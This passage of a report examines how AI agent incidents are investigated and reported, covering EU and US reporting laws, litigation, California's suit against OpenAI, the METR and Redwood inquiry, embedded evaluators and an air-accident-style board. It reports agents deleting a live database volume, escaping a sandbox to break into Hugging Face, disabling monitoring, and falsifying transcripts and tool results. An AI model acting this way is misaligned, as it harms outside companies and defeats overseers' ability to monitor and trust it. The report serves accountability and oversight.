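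A sample of only failures also can't show which conditions distinguish failures from successes. Suppose 90% of all agents have more access than they need. Even if access had no effect on the risk, four incidents chosen at random would all involve excess access about 66% of the time. The case against excess access therefore depends more on how it allows damage than on how many incidents involved it. For example, the PocketOS agent could not have deleted the live volume with a token that lacked permission to delete it.

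### When a review stops at "the model erred"

Abdelwahab's review of PocketOS identifies the missing delay and the excessive permissions, both of which Railway can change and test. His remark that a next-word predictor "is going to do what a next word predictor does" is much less useful, because it would explain any action by any language model. It doesn't help predict when the agent will delete something again or check whether a repair has worked.

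Under METR's framework for investigating propensities, companies would trace the most serious incidents back to the agent's "motives", according to The Decoder. That takes far more work than fixing a token, and few companies other than developers have the necessary access. Most deployers can reasonably limit the agent's permissions and send the transcript to the developer instead.

A review can also end too early, by blaming the test environment and looking no further. If Anthropic had stuck with its July diagnosis, it might have closed the faulty connection and thought the problem largely solved. But the same model also attacked outsiders in AISI's test, where the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, the day before AISI's agents began misbehaving, and published them on 30 July. An earlier warning to other testers might have prompted AISI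 to reconsider its set-up.

Because Anthropic continued its investigation, it has a test for the behaviour as well as a repaired connection. It has added a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution to the checks it runs before releasing a model. In its simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true here. Anthropic therefore doesn't know how often they would do the same to a real company.

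## Reporting duties and outside investigators

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI voluntarily published most of what the public knows about their agents' misconduct. Laws in Europe and the United States require reports of some AI incidents, but their definitions exclude many cases where an agent damages a system without injuring anyone.

### Laws written for AI

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A general coding agent like Replit's usually isn't high-risk. The provider has to report a serious incident to the national authority in the country where it happened, and a business that only uses the system has to tell the provider. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental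 rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider can send an incomplete report first. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form has fields for the product's identity and software version, and for the dates when the incident began, ended and was discovered. Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An investigator who wants to edit an agent's memory to test a theory should therefore use a copy.

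The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, the report should cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and an analysis of the root cause. The Hugging Face break-in resembles the breaches this covers, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and it is less clear that the duty extends to such a model.

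| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer to the AI Office | Under the code, the same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 August 2025; enforceable a year later |
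| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The first date needs checking for each product because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. New York's reporting duty has not yet begun. Sidhu and colleagues explain that amendments to the RAISE Act replaced its original thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, with California's definition.

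That definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts. The first three require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour.

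According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because nobody died or was injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The lack of injuries rules out most of the law's definition of a reportable incident. The point about evaluations is weaker, because the exclusion applies only to the part about deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. If agents falsified their transcripts to fool a scorer, that might still be reportable, but the state would have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

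A later case seems closer to meeting the definition. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If they did so deceptively, whether the case meets the definition again depends on how much the risk rose. Outsiders may never learn whether a developer filed a report, because SB 53 requires developers to notify the state but not the public.

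### Data-breach and cybersecurity law

Older laws cover some of what the AI laws leave out. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental loss or destruction as well as disclosure, so it doesn't require an attacker. An organisation must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. California's narrower breach law requires notice, generally within 30 days, when an unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted personal information.

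If the bookings lost in the PocketOS deletion included data covered by the GDPR, the car rental companies might have had to report the loss even though Railway later recovered the data. California's law would probably not have applied, because nobody took the data. If the agent had instead emailed the bookings to a stranger, both laws might have applied.

Other duties depend on the kind of company. The EU's NIS2 rules require organisations in important sectors to send an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. These deadlines can expire before anyone knows whether an agent misread an instruction or followed a planted one, so the first notice should describe the effects without committing to a cause.

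Breach laws mostly put the duty to notify on whoever holds the data. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim may have to notify people while the agent's developer has no matching duty. Hugging Face published its first notice without knowing whose agents were responsible. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no law then in force required AI developers to disclose such escapes publicly.

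### When an incident begins

A deadline is only useful if people agree on when it starts. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. The Commission's form has a field for an "end date" but doesn't make clear whether this is the date the harm ended or the date of the repair.

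OpenAI's responders discovered on 27 June that agents were exchanging messages and using a shared server to get into the rest of the network. If the law had counted that discovery as an incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after they did. Even if the state had done nothing with the report, writing it could have forced OpenAI to decide whether to continue the run.

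That would require a duty to report near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely and AI developers do not. Sidhu and colleagues note that requiring more reports gives the authorities who read them more work. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A scheme that relies only on developers' monitors could miss a large share of incidents, and there has been little work on helping the public report what they see.

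Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on what reports are for. A regulator deciding which cases to investigate needs only a short notice, while one looking for causes needs logs and configurations. The sensible compromise is a short early notice that lists the evidence the company has saved, followed by a full report, because root causes reported in the first days would mostly be guesses.

### How litigation shapes the evidence

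In US federal courts, an organisation must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the organisation, require a finding that it meant to deprive the other side of those records. State courts have their own rules.

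For an agent incident, this means suspending automatic deletion of transcripts, memory versions, container snapshots and staff messages about the incident. A company that normally deletes transcripts after 30 days has to keep those from the affected runs. It may also need to keep the model itself. OpenAI locked away its research model as a safety measure instead of deleting it, and so also kept what could be important evidence.

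Preservation orders can override normal privacy settings. In May 2025 the judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until September. But an order can't recover text that a provider never stored because of zero-retention terms.

Legal privilege lets an organisation withhold some material from outside investigators. In the US, attorney–client privilege protects confential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product rule gives some protection to documents prepared for expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, and an existing transcript doesn't become privileged when lawyers collect it.

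A company may have to disclose an outside investigator's report in a lawsuit even if its lawyers oversaw the work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security company's report on the bank's data breach. Capital One's lawyers had overseen the investigation, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit, and the bank had shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees. Many US companies now run two investigations, one to repair the system and another to advise the lawyers.

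The separation can be reasonable if the repair team still writes down what it finds. It does harm when lawyers discourage engineers from recording why they made a decision, because others then can't understand the decision well enough to fix it. OpenAI's public report doesn't explain why its on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. Legal caution may be one reason for the omission, though there is no direct evidence of that.

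### California's suit against OpenAI

Several US states have used their legal powers to seek the information that OpenAI left out. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird joined a coalition of states that called for transparency about the break-in. Alabama went further in August by issuing a subpoena, which a court can enforce (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened an investigation in September and then served its own subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The article also mentions reports that a federal inquiry into several developers was likely to escalate.

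On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the state doesn't have to show that the break-in meets the definition of a critical safety incident. It argues that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled people about its safeguards. The state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices.

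The complaint also makes new allegations. It states that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The opening pages don't define a loss of control, so the number could include anything from a blocked connection to another break-in. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has refused to describe all the incidents it knows about, and has answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

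These are one side's claims, and some are open to question. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's published chronology, responders stopped the runs on 19 July, the day before the companies compared credentials. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and said it would continue to share information with the state.

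If the case goes ahead, the state can seek internal messages and question the people who made the decisions in May, June and July. OpenAI will then have a strong reason to say as little as possible outside the case. A lawsuit can compel evidence that a voluntary inquiry can't get, but it may take years, and a settlement could leave much of that evidence unpublished.

### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

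METR and Redwood Research agreed the terms of their inquiry with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. They would answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking test contributed to the misconduct.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, which the investigators could not check, and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. These dates left out the message boards of May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope.

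The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except their description of the scope and terms. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

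They defend working this way. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They admit that these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but stand by their substantive conclusions. They also argue that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable and that the inquiry sets an excellent precedent.

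The results partly support them. The inquiry began about a week after OpenAI made the incident public, long before a court could have ordered anything comparable. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data in early drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied far more transcripts. OpenAI probably had a reason to fill those gaps because the investigators were free to publish the limits of their evidence.

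But critics have good reason to say that this was not independent. The company under investigation chose the period, supplied the data, helped set the questions and could edit the result. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this had some influence on them, but disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it.

Under these terms, the investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. As a result, nobody had the job of reconciling OpenAI's statement about its logs with the false entries the investigators found in transcripts. The inquiry was a good voluntary examination of the agents' conduct, but it didn't independently investigate OpenAI.

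### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

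OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduces a more limited pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

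The scopes differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which lets readers tell whether evaluators found no problem or had no chance to look for one.

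Safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

Outside investigators need broad access more than they need a long stay, because they rarely know at the start which records will matter. OpenAI used keywords to select the first set of transcripts it gave METR and Redwood, and that selection led them to miss the falsified tool results. An investigator with employee-level access could have searched more widely on the first day. An evaluator whose agreement covers only alignment tests might be in the building during a break-in and still have no right to see the server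 logs.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is also too generous in one respect, because an examiner has a legal right to enter a bank, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement. METR is also reviewing Anthropic's four hacking incidents and taking part in OpenAI's pilot, so a few organisations now do much of the outside checking, and they rely on the goodwill of the companies they check.

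### A board like an air-accident investigator

Another proposal is a public body that would investigate serious AI incidents the way the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for a "National Algorithms Safety Board" since 2016. The NTSB can demand records and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or make rules. It publishes the facts, the probable cause and safety recommendations.

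The NTSB invites the airline and the manufacturer to help because they understand the aircraft, but it decides the scope and writes the conclusions itself. US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, though its investigators' factual findings can still be used. The law also restricts the release of cockpit recordings. People can therefore help find the cause with less fear of creating evidence against themselves.

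| Investigator | What it can compel | What it can publish | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Records and testimony, subject to challenge in court | Evidence in court filings, unless a judge seals it | Privileged communications; often trade secrets |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Nothing | Findings on seven questions, after redaction | Any non-public information OpenAI removed |
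| METR at Anthropic | Nothing beyond the agreed access | Reports that Anthropic can't veto | Material covered by narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Nothing beyond the agreed scope | Their own reports, possibly after a delay | Confidential information |
| A board with the NTSB's powers | Records and testimony | Facts, probable cause and recommendations | Sensitive recordings; its conclusions, in damages suits |

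A board with these powers could have investigated the whole period from May to late July, interviewed the staff who let the run continue, and asked for controlled reruns of the locked model. Such a board would be the best way to investigate the few cases in which an agent seriously harms outsiders, but it would be excessive for most database deletions.

In 2022, the US set up a similar board for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It published a harshly critical review of a break-in at Microsoft in 2024. But it could not compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI board would need subpoena power and a legal basis that makes it harder to abolish.

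An investigation board would also need records to examine. Air-accident investigators can rely on flight recorders because the rules require airliners to carry them. Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap, and propose guidelines and a template to start filling it. Until developers and deployers have to keep complete records of what their agents do, even a board with full legal powers could find that nobody had saved the transcript it needed.
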